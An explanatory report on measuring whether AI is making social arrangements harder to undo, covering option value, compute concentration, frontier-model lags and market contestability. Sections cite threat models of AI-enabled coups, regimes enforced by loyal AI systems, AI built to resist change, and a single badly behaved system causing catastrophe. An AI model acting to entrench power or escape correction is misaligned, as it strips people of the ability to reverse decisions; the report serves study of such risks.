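# Indicators that reversibility is shrinking during the AI transition

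## What does it mean for reversibility to shrink, and what must an indicator do?

The reversibility of a social arrangement is the likelihood that people can still undo it within a given time and without more expense or hardship than they can bear. The arrangement may be a law, a market structure, a form of government or a public service that runs on software. As artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through economies and governments, many such arrangements are changing at once, and some of the new ones may be hard to undo. An indicator of shrinking reversibility is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly to detect whether arrangements are becoming harder to undo. Candidates include the share of the world's computing power held by a few owners, the number of bodies that can block a decision, and the time a hospital would need to return to working without an AI system. Most come from older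 fields, such as competition policy and comparative politics, whose practitioners collected them for other purposes.

### Who could undo it, how fast and at what cost

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs one way. A person who spends the afternoon playing tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. Sunstein (2008) complains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that irreversibility remains poorly defined even though statutes and treaties rely on it.

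To be usable, the definition must name an actor, a period and a budget. Let r be the probability that a particular actor, if it tried, could undo the arrangement within time t at a cost of at most c. A ministry that has handed its benefit claims to an AI system might have an r close to 1 over five years with a generous budget, but close to 0 over a month. r also depends on the actor, since the minister may be able to cancel the contract but the claimants cannot. Two observers with different actors in mind can therefore disagree about whether reversibility has fallen and both be right. For example, a ruler who no longer needs parliament's consent can reverse policies more easily, but everyone else has lost a means of reversing the ruler's decisions.

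The words "if it tried" distinguish low reversibility from inertia. Many arrangements last for decades because nobody with the power to change them cares to, so their age is poor evidence about r. An arrangement that ended quickly was not necessarily easy to undo, either. The Nazi regime lasted only twelve years, but foreign armies ended it, and the Germans who lived under it had very little chance of doing so themselves.

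Reversibility also comes in degrees, and effects can be undone in two ways. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes effects that fade once people stop sustaining them from effects that somebody must actively reverse. A subsidy's effects are mostly of the first kind, while closing a training college for air traffic controllers has effects of the second kind, because reopening the college does not bring back the instructors.

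Lock-in is the end point, the state in which those who live under an arrangement can no longer undo it. The literature has two main definitions. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in by what people are able to change, as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to alter. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, defines it by what is likely to happen. On this definition, a feature of the future is locked in from the date after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain at all probable. Forethought prefers its own definition because Ord's requires deciding whose options count, which is awkward when an institution contains AI systems built to dislike certain changes. But it concedes that its definition cannot distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's best guess from a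 reflective society that could change its mind and probably will not. This is a serious drawback for measuring reversibility, since the reflective society has kept its r high. Ord's definition suits that purpose better, and anyone measuring reversibility has to decide whose options count anyway.

### Why the option to reverse has value

The economic case for caution about irreversible steps dates from 1974, when two papers made it independently. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered the development of natural areas and concluded that efficient policy will generally involve some restriction of development. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry took the case of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain future value with its average, and then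 treat the averages as certain, will choose the irreversible option too often. This holds even for risk-neutral planners, who care only about the average result, because the method ignores what they could learn by waiting. Planners who wait can find out what the forest is worth before deciding whether to build the road, but after building it they can no longer act on what they learn.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example of a similar case. An owner can preserve a forest or convert it to farmland, and will learn after one period whether it holds something valuable, such as useful genetic material. If it does, preserving it throughout yields 320, while converting it after the first period yields 140. If it does not, preserving it yields 60 and late conversion still yields 140. An owner who waits can therefore choose the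 better use and get 320 or 140. Committing at the outset to permanent preservation yields 320 or 60, which is 80 less than waiting if the forest holds nothing valuable. Clearing the forest at once rules out the 320. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares immediate clearance with permanent preservation. When waiting is possible, clearance must be worth more than waiting, which is a stricter test. Quasi-option value is the amount by which the expected value of waiting exceeds that of the better immediate commitment.

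AI systems seldom present so clean a choice between now and later. More often an organisation adopts something and hopes to be able to back out, and a simpler calculation fits. Suppose that an arrangement, say the automation of a tax authority's audits, will prove worth +10 with probability 0.6 or −10 with probability 0.4. If it turns out badly, the authority can undo it with probability r and return to zero. The expected value is then

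0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (1 − r) × (−10) = 2 + 4r.

The arrangement is worth 2 if it can't be undone and 6 if it certainly can, so in the best case two thirds of its value comes from the possibility of undoing it. If r falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the value drops from 5.6 to 3.6, even though the audits run as before and are just as likely to succeed. A large enough fall can overturn the original decision. If the alternative is worth a certain 3, adoption makes sense only while r is above 0.25.

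If returning to the old system costs money, the option to reverse is worth less. At a cost of 5, it adds 2r instead of 4r. The authority also has to notice in time that the audits have gone wrong. Leaving that cost aside, if the authority notices in time with probability q, the expected value becomes 2 + 4qr, so even a perfect ability to reverse is worth nothing if the authority never finds out. The OECD similarly points out that delay gains nothing when nobody can learn anything in the meantime.

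These arguments do not make a general case for holding back. The OECD notes that climate policy involves two irreversibilities, the money sunk into cutting emissions and the warming that continues while governments wait. AI poses the same problem, since a hospital that postpones a good diagnostic system loses patients it could have saved. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper, found that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. There is still reason to give up something for flexibility. Sunstein calls this an "irreversibility premium", and its size depends on the case.

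### Why AI might lower reversibility

Forethought lists what has brought down governments in the past, including foreign intervention, the death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. It then considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Rebellions have often succeeded because soldiers or security forces launched them or stood aside. A regime whose enforcers are AI systems loyal to its goals would not face that danger. AI systems also do not age, and their owners can store copies in many places and use error correction to keep them exact for as long as they like.

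The historical evidence on some of these points is mixed. On succession, Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks it was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would have held power only four years longer. Forethought claims only that lasting institutions would be feasible, not that anyone will build them, and it is less sure that AI systems would keep their goals than that their data would survive. Its horizon of millions of years is far longer than any indicator needs. The mechanism that matters here, rulers no longer depending on people who can refuse, could operate within a decade.

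Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming a dictator. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they could not run without human participation. Once machines do the work more cheaply, decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose ground to those who do not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Citizens could try to protect their economic position through politics, but the companies that gain from automation can spend their gains on influencing politics and public opinion. In the terms used above, r falls because the instruments of reversal weaken together, just when people come to need them. This is an argument about incentives more than a body of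 evidence, but observers could test it. Measures of people's economic and political influence should decline together, and a fall in one that left the other untouched for years would count against the argument.

Dependence is another route. Stead and Hobbs note in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that a society may come to rely on AI systems without anyone planning it, because the alternatives have disappeared. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines a sudden route, in which AI enables a coup.

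*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November essay linked to Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23% chance of the worst outcome, in which fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

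These numbers have wide ranges, and nonplus says they come from gut estimates mixed with a simple model whose inputs are finer-grained gut estimates. The 23% is best read as a measure of how worried one informed person is. It could not serve as an indicator, since a change in it next year might reflect a change in the world or a change of mood. The reasoning behind the 8% is more useful for measurement because it depends on governments' actual ability to see what AI companies are doing and restrain them, which can weaken.

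Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that this account assumes too fast a transition. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of AI methods from their diffusion, the slower process of building products and reorganising work around them. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work before they saw much benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face similar limits, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and institutions to have time to adapt.

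If they are right, lead times are long and even slow indicators will be enough. But slow adoption does not make reversal easy, and an arrangement that took thirty years to build can be among the hardest to dismantle. Their view also concerns adoption across a whole society, whereas the routes that worry nonplus require only that a government or a leading company use powerful systems. Both sides could be right about the cases they have in mind.

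Other writers question the direction of the effect, so anyone measuring r has to allow for it to rise. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a future in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their own earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. Page also describes a much darker scenario, modelled on Orwell's *1984*.

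### Binding on purpose

People sometimes reduce reversibility on purpose. Constitutions prevent an ordinary majority from removing certain rights, and a treaty that any party could leave overnight would provide little reassurance. Forethought argues that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from becoming permanent. It suggests that a plausible ideal is an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

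In the tax example, binding might reduce r from 0.9 to 0.4 but raise the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.85, because others now trust the arrangement and invest in it. The expected value would then rise from 5.6 to 7.6, making the loss of flexibility worth accepting. Without the gain in trust, the expected value would fall to 3.6.

Good examples of deliberate binding usually have published rules for who can undo them and how. An amendment to the United States Constitution needs the approval of three quarters of the states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. An arrangement that became hard to undo without anyone choosing this, or that binds everyone except its designer, deserves more suspicion than one with the same r and published rules for undoing it. A low reading on an indicator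 is therefore a reason to look at how the arrangement came about before calling for a response.

### Four tests for an indicator

An indicator must first measure the right thing, which is difficult because r describes what would happen if somebody tried to reverse a change, and usually nobody is trying. Counting actual attempts is misleading, since people mostly attempt reversals they expect to achieve. As r falls, attempts become rare, and their absence is easily mistaken for contentment. Observers can instead stage trials, for instance by switching a system off for a day, or measure the means of reversal, such as money, trained staff, legal powers and rival suppliers. Legal powers are the easiest of these to count but can be the most deceptive, because a regulator may have the statutory right to shut down a system that no hospital in the country could do without.

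The second requirement is consistent measurement. Two competent people applying the definition to the same facts should arrive at nearly the same figure, and the definition should stay the same from year to year so that a change in the figure reflects a change in the world. Kulveit and colleagues treat measuring human influence as a research problem in its own right and consider it difficult. There is no settled unit for measuring, for example, how much of a decision an official made and how much came from the software.

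An indicator must also resist manipulation by people a warning would embarrass. They can falsify the figure, or change the thing measured without changing the underlying situation. For example, a government that wants to look easy to replace can raise the count of opposition parties by licensing a dozen that pose no threat to it. This test is in tension with the previous one, because a fixed, public definition helps honest measurers agree but also shows manipulators what to fake.

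The remaining test is timeliness, and it has an exact form. The lead time, L, runs from the moment when the quantity reaches its warning level, whether or not anyone has seen the figure yet, to the moment when acting no longer helps. An indicator is timely only if

measuring delay + deciding delay + acting delay < L.

If a statistics office publishes an annual figure eight months after the year ends, a change in early January reaches the public about 20 months later. If parliament then needs 12 months to agree on a response and the authorities need another 12 to carry it out, the whole process takes 44 months, which is too slow if the lead time is 36 months. Quarterly figures with a one-month lag would cut the first delay to four months and the total to 28, which is soon enough. But if the lead time shrank to 18 months, no improvement in statistics would help, because deciding and acting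 alone take 24.

Nobody knows L in advance, and it differs from one response to another. For example, a merger is easier to block before it happens than to unwind five years later. There is also no reason to expect L to stay constant. Forethought expects AGI to speed up the social and technical processes behind shifts of power, while parliaments and courts may well keep their present schedules. Measurers can set the warning level lower so that the alarm sounds earlier, but this will cause more false alarms.

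## How concentrated are computing power and frontier AI capability?

A customer can drop an AI supplier more easily when another supplier could do the same work, and a government can restrain a company more easily when the country does not depend on that company alone. The number of organisations able to build and run the most capable systems is therefore a natural candidate for an indicator. To assess this, observers estimate who has the compute, meaning the computing power needed to train and run AI systems, and measure how far other developers are behind the frontier, the highest level of capability anyone has reached.

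### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the effective number

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares. A monopolist has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms have 4 × 25² = 2,500. Because squaring gives large shares more weight, the HHI rises to 5,200 if one of the four firms has 70% and the others have 10% each. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number, which is how many equal-sized parties would produce the same concentration. It is 4 for the equal firms and 1.9 for the unequal ones. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI exceeds 1,800.

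The best public figures on compute come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Compute (thousand H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share (%) | Share squared |
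|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19.4 | 377 |
| Meta | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16.3 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 | 551–700 | 10.0 | 101 |

The HHI among these five is about 2,220, and the effective number is 4.5, close to the maximum of 5. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the merging parties' shares. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind merged, the HHI would rise by about 1,470, to 3,690, and the effective number would fall to 2.7.

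The error ranges are wide enough to affect the measured concentration. With DeepMind at the top of its range and the other four at their central estimates, the effective number is 4.1. With DeepMind at the top and the other four at the bottom, it is 3.6 and the HHI is about 2,810. The most even combination within the ranges gives an effective number of nearly 4.9 and an HHI of about 2,060. Both extremes require several errors to coincide, so the true values probably lie well between them. A merger of the two largest users would be detectable despite this uncertainty, but a slow drift in the effective number from 4.5 to 4.1 would not.

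Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains where the uncertainty comes from. Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their computers between frontier AI and other business, such as advertising. OpenAI disclosed its capacity, 1.9 gigawatts, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives almost the same amount of compute. Anthropic's figure comes mainly from a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year.

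The figures are also published after a long delay. Epoch released its December 2025 estimates in September 2026, and on that timetable a shift in January 2026 would not appear until September 2027.

### Owning compute and using it

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so ranking companies by the compute they own gives quite different results from ranking them by the compute they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch calculates these shares by dividing chip makers' sales among buyers, using company statements and analysts' estimates.

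The five developers' share of use is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to install. The September figures for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of that total. If installation takes six months, the world total falls to about 12 million and their share rises to roughly half. Epoch judged in May that they probably had less than half.

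The HHI depends heavily on the denominator. Measured against 16 million, the same five developers contribute only about 325 points to a worldwide index. The rest of the compute serves recommendation systems, smaller developers, models for biology and robotics, and other purposes. A newcomer with enough money and staff could switch some of it to frontier AI and try to challenge the leaders.

That reserve could shrink quickly. In what Epoch calls a naive illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. This is not a forecast, since annual spending on AI infrastructure is already close to a trillion dollars and may not keep growing at this pace. If all five developers quadrupled their compute together, the HHI calculated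 above would stay at 2,220 while they absorbed most of the reserve, so their combined share of the world total would be a better early warning.

Ownership and use of computing power matter for different kinds of reversal, because the user decides what to train but the owner can refuse to renew the contract. Contracts can also shift use without moving any chips, and much faster than anyone can build a data centre. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Moving that amount from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December figures raises the HHI from 2,220 to about 2,360.

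### Counting developers at the frontier

Some developers get more capability out of their compute than others. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 86 times as much compute as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though its estimates for closed models are speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year later and scores slightly higher.

Those scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Any single benchmark, or standard test, stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale on which success at harder tests counts for more. The underlying statistical model gives each AI model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a steepness a, and it predicts that

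score = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, Epoch AI can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. Models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks make it possible to compare an old model tested only on easy ones with a new model tested only on hard ones. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

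A follower's lag is how long ago the frontier first reached the follower's current score. In the first months of 2026, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's earlier figure was three months and 7 points. Every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, trailed American ones by an average of seven months in that period, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

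*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, which come from a different index maintained by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. A lag grows by one day each day until the follower releases something better.

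The number of frontier developers therefore depends on the cut-off and the date. By the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI led on May 1, 2026. Google DeepMind and Anthropic were each 2.3 months behind, Meta 2.8, Moonshot and Alibaba 5.4, Z.ai 8.8 and xAI 9.7.

| Developers within | On May 1, 2026 | On June 1, if nobody had improved during May |
|---|---|---|
| three months of the leader | 4 | 1 |
| six months | 6 | 4 |
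| twelve months | 8 | 8 |

With a three-month cut-off, the count can drop from four to one in a month when nothing has happened. The count hardly moves with a twelve-month cut-off, but it then includes companies whose best model is no better than what the leader had nine months earlier. A sensible compromise is to use six months and average the count over a few release cycles.

Only a rough count is possible for early December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top two models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI in October. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched Fable 5.1, so Google and Moonshot were both about 93 days behind. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 about level with Claude Fable 5 on coding tasks, which would place Meta alongside Amazon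 at 177 days behind. By this count, two developers were within three months of the frontier and six were within six months, but the calculation mixes three indices and covers only released models.

The scores are uncertain. In the table used for the May count, the range for the leading model, GPT-5.5 Pro, was 155.8 to 167.5, and the range for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was 148.4 to 159.3. There is less doubt about which model was ahead than the overlap suggests, because part of the error affects all models alike. Epoch has since changed its method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that the new version has better-founded error estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Within days, Tim H (2026) showed in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on how perfect scores are handled. A score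 of exactly 100% implies infinite capability in the formula above, so it has to be replaced with a slightly lower one, and the choice of replacement affects the results. Epoch also revises old scores as new data arrive. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in an early analysis and 169 in October. Counts from different years are therefore best compared after recalculating all of them from the same version of the index.

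The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The larger figure may be more accurate, because developers can train on questions similar to those on public tests, deliberately or not. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026. The leader also varies by field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's model in software.

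A high score does not guarantee that one model can replace another at work, either. In October Mantell and Stewart reported a trial of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work. The open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the best closed models handled fairly well. Epoch later repeated the exercise with newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A trial on its own tasks is a better guide than an ECI score for an organisation that wants to change suppliers.

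### What the developers have in common

All these counts treat each developer as independent, but five companies that one supplier could shut down together are not five independent alternatives. Analysts should therefore repeat the count for each thing the developers depend on.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI rented data centre capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, while Google, Meta and SpaceX had their own data centres. Grouping these five developers by main supplier still gives five groups, but grouping them by any shared supplier gives one, because Google also has contracts to supply OpenAI and Meta, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Neither count is quite right. A developer with four suppliers can survive losing one, though perhaps not during a shortage. It seems fairer to say that Google, Meta and SpaceX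 could keep operating on their own machines, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have 48% of the five developers' compute, could not.

Ownership overlaps as well, since Google and Amazon both own large stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. The HHI would remain 2,220 if Google's stake gave it no influence, but if it gave Google full control, Google and Anthropic would count as one developer, which would raise the HHI to about 3,220 and reduce the effective number of developers to 3.1. The actual HHI is somewhere between these figures and depends on voting rights and contracts that outsiders only partly know.

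Concentration is higher among chip makers. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI rely mainly on them. Google designs its own chips. Anthropic uses several kinds, but Amazon's probably provided about half of its capacity at the end of 2025. Grouping the five companies by main chip designer gives three groups, with an HHI of about 4,040 and an effective number of 2.5. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the advanced processors for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so the effective number of manufacturers is 1.

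The effective number is also 1 for governments. All five developers belong to American companies, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A second government counts only if the cut-off is loose enough to include Chinese developers, which in May 2026 meant about five and a half months. Compute is also concentrated in the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Regardless of how the remaining 18% is divided, the HHI by country is between 5,280 and 5,610 and the effective number is between 1.8 and 1.9.

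The relevant number depends on what people want to undo. A hospital dissatisfied with its AI supplier has at least four or five real alternatives. But if the American government decided to take control of frontier AI, or to deny it to another country, the number of domestic developers would make little difference. This seriously limits the usefulness of the usual market-share figures, because more than half of the risk in nonplus's estimate involved a head of government.

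### Will the gaps close or widen?

Recent estimates disagree on whether open-weight models are catching up with the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from Artificial Analysis and shows their lag falling from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was narrowest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and says the gap resets with every release cycle.

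Forecasts from such charts can be wrong. Dborin's *Prediction* examined a popular chart of the gap on the Artificial Analysis index, under a headline predicting a frontier open model on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues at MIT argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that much of this disagreement is built into the measures. They compare a developer whose training spending grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the effective compute of both grows exponentially, by a factor of b a year for the first and a smaller factor a for the second. After t years, their performance differs by P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀). The researchers call a metric "meek", after the biblical meek who inherit the earth, if this difference shrinks to zero over time for every such pair of growth rates,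 and "mighty" otherwise.

They prove that any metric with an upper limit is meek, provided that performance never falls as compute rises. Both developers approach the same ceiling, so the gap between them shrinks toward zero. Under a mild condition on how smoothly they grow, metrics without a ceiling are meek only if they rise more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If performance rises with log C, for instance, the gap is t × log(b/a), which widens every year.

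Two metrics for the same model can fall on opposite sides of this line. Suppose a task has many steps and fails if any step goes wrong. Two developers both start with an 8% chance of error at each step. Each year, the fixed-budget developer halves its error rate, while the big spender cuts its rate to a quarter of what it was.

| Year | Success per step, fixed budget | Success per step, big spender | Longest task with a 50% chance of success, fixed budget | The same, big spender |
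|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| 1 | 96% | 98% | 17 | 34 |
| 3 | 99% | 99.9% | 69 | 554 |
| 5 | 99.75% | 99.99% | 277 | about 8,900 |

The gap in success per step peaks at two percentage points in the first year and then shrinks, while the gap in task length keeps growing. The small developer could accurately be described as almost caught up on the first measure and 32 times worse on the second.

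The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no ceiling and, according to Fogelson and colleagues, rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch's two estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier, three months for 7 points and four months for 8, imply slightly different speeds. An indicator series should therefore record both points and months.

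The right metric depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to replace a supplier needs a system that does a fixed job well enough, and for this the result about ceilings is encouraging. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where engines keep improving but any cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans doesn't need the best engine. Relative strength is decisive for someone who needs to defend a network against the leader's systems or compete with the leader for power. A small lead may then be enough to win, however high both sides score. So capability could spread widely while the means of resisting the strongest actor remained concentrated.

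The proofs concern the long run. Fogelson and colleagues caution that on a meek metric the gap normally widens before it narrows, and the widening could last long enough for the leader to entrench itself. They also assume that most technical progress eventually reaches everyone. Leading developers may keep their best methods secret, which would slow others' progress in catching up but not stop it as long as some advances are shared. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that leading developers will probably gain an advantage of this kind by training models directly on feedback from their many users. It treats the long-term gap as depending more on economics than on technical ability. Fogelson and colleagues note that the spending gap may itself narrow if revenue stops growing with compute.

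According to the same theory, restrictions on chip exports can keep China behind the United States indefinitely on a mighty metric, but can only delay it on a meek one. The United States has a 72% share of compute and China has 10%. To draw level in five years, China would need to multiply its stock each year by about one and a half times as much as the United States does, for example 3.7-fold compared with 2.5-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, adds that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Epoch's ownership data probably understate China's share somewhat because they do not account for smuggling, and Stewart cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

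The American lead is not secure. In *The Compute Coalition*, Winter-Levy and two Carnegie Endowment colleagues (2026) model the returns on data centres in different countries and conclude that construction speed matters more than electricity prices or tax. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest, but an extra year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Permit times and waits for grid connections are therefore useful indicators of where compute will be in a few years.

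### Does a larger number make reversal easier?

The main objection to treating a higher count as good news is that having more developers also means more of them racing each other, which makes it harder for anyone to slow down or withdraw a system that turns out to be dangerous. The lag between the leader and its nearest pursuer limits how long the leader can pause without losing its place. A company 93 days ahead can stop for about three months if the pursuer carries on. A shorter lag gives users more alternatives but leaves the leader less time to be cautious.

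A simple calculation shows both effects. Suppose a customer wants to leave its supplier, and each other developer has a 50% chance of being a workable replacement. The customer succeeds with probability 0.5 if the market has two developers, 0.88 if it has four, and 0.99 if it has eight. Suppose also that regulators want all developers to withdraw a certain kind of system, and each would agree with probability 0.8. The chance that all agree is 0.64 with two developers, 0.41 with four, and 0.17 with eight. Going from four developers to eight raises the customer's chance only slightly but cuts the regulators' chance by more than half.

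Real decisions are not independent in this way. One law could bind all five American developers at once, which would make a joint withdrawal much easier than the calculation suggests. This benefit of sharing a government disappears once Chinese developers are close behind. A developer may also agree more readily if it knows the others have. Open-weight models make withdrawal harder, because their makers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

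There is also disagreement about how a larger number of capable models would affect risk. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if one badly behaved system is enough for a catastrophe, the least safe model in circulation determines the risk, and each additional developer adds another chance of producing such a system. If well-behaved systems can defend against the others, the average model's safety matters more, and having more models may protect people. Nobody has settled which view is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between threats such as biological weapons and fraud.

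The objection therefore shows that the number of developers is a poor general measure of reversibility, but not that fewer developers would be better. A single developer would have no one to race, but users could not switch to another, and whoever controlled that company would decide whether to withdraw a system. The number of developers within six months of the frontier, adjusted for shared clouds, chips and owners, is useful for judging how easily a supplier could be replaced. Stopping a dangerous line of development depends instead on how many separate parties would have to agree to halt, so a rise in that number is a warning sign.

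## Can new firms still displace the leading AI companies?

Contestability is the ease with which a newcomer can challenge and replace an established firm. It needs its own measures because the HHI covers only the firms already in the market. Customers may be better protected in a market with two sellers, either of which a newcomer could replace within a year, than in one with ten sellers and no way for new firms to enter.

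### Hit-and-run entry

*Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982) presents a theory that Baumol developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig. In this theory, a market is perfectly contestable if entry is free and exit costs nothing. Entry is free if a newcomer can produce as cheaply and as well as the established firm, even if starting up is expensive. Exit costs nothing if a departing firm can recover what it spent on entering, apart from normal wear, for instance by selling its equipment.

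In a perfectly contestable market, a firm can enter and leave without losing money it cannot recover. Suppose a monopolist in such a market charges $12 for something that costs $10 to make. A newcomer can buy the same equipment, charge $11 and take the customers. When the monopolist cuts its price, the newcomer sells the equipment and leaves with its profit. Because anyone could do this, the monopolist cannot keep its price above its costs for long, even if no newcomer ever appears. With two or more sellers, the price must fall to the cost of making one more unit. Baumol concluded that high concentration and a long absence of entry may be "signs of virtue", but only where unrecoverable entry costs are negligible. He also stressed that real markets are rarely perfectly contestable.

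The argument fails when entry has unrecoverable costs, because a newcomer risks losing them, while the established firm has already spent its own. Suppose entry costs $10 billion, the newcomer could recover $4 billion of that on leaving, and the established firm will match any lower price after six months. Entry is worthwhile only if the newcomer earns more than $6 billion in those six months. The established firm can therefore make almost $12 billion a year in excess profit without attracting a newcomer. If it could match prices within a month, that limit would rise to $72 billion a year. The HHI would be the same in both cases because the number of sellers doesn't change.

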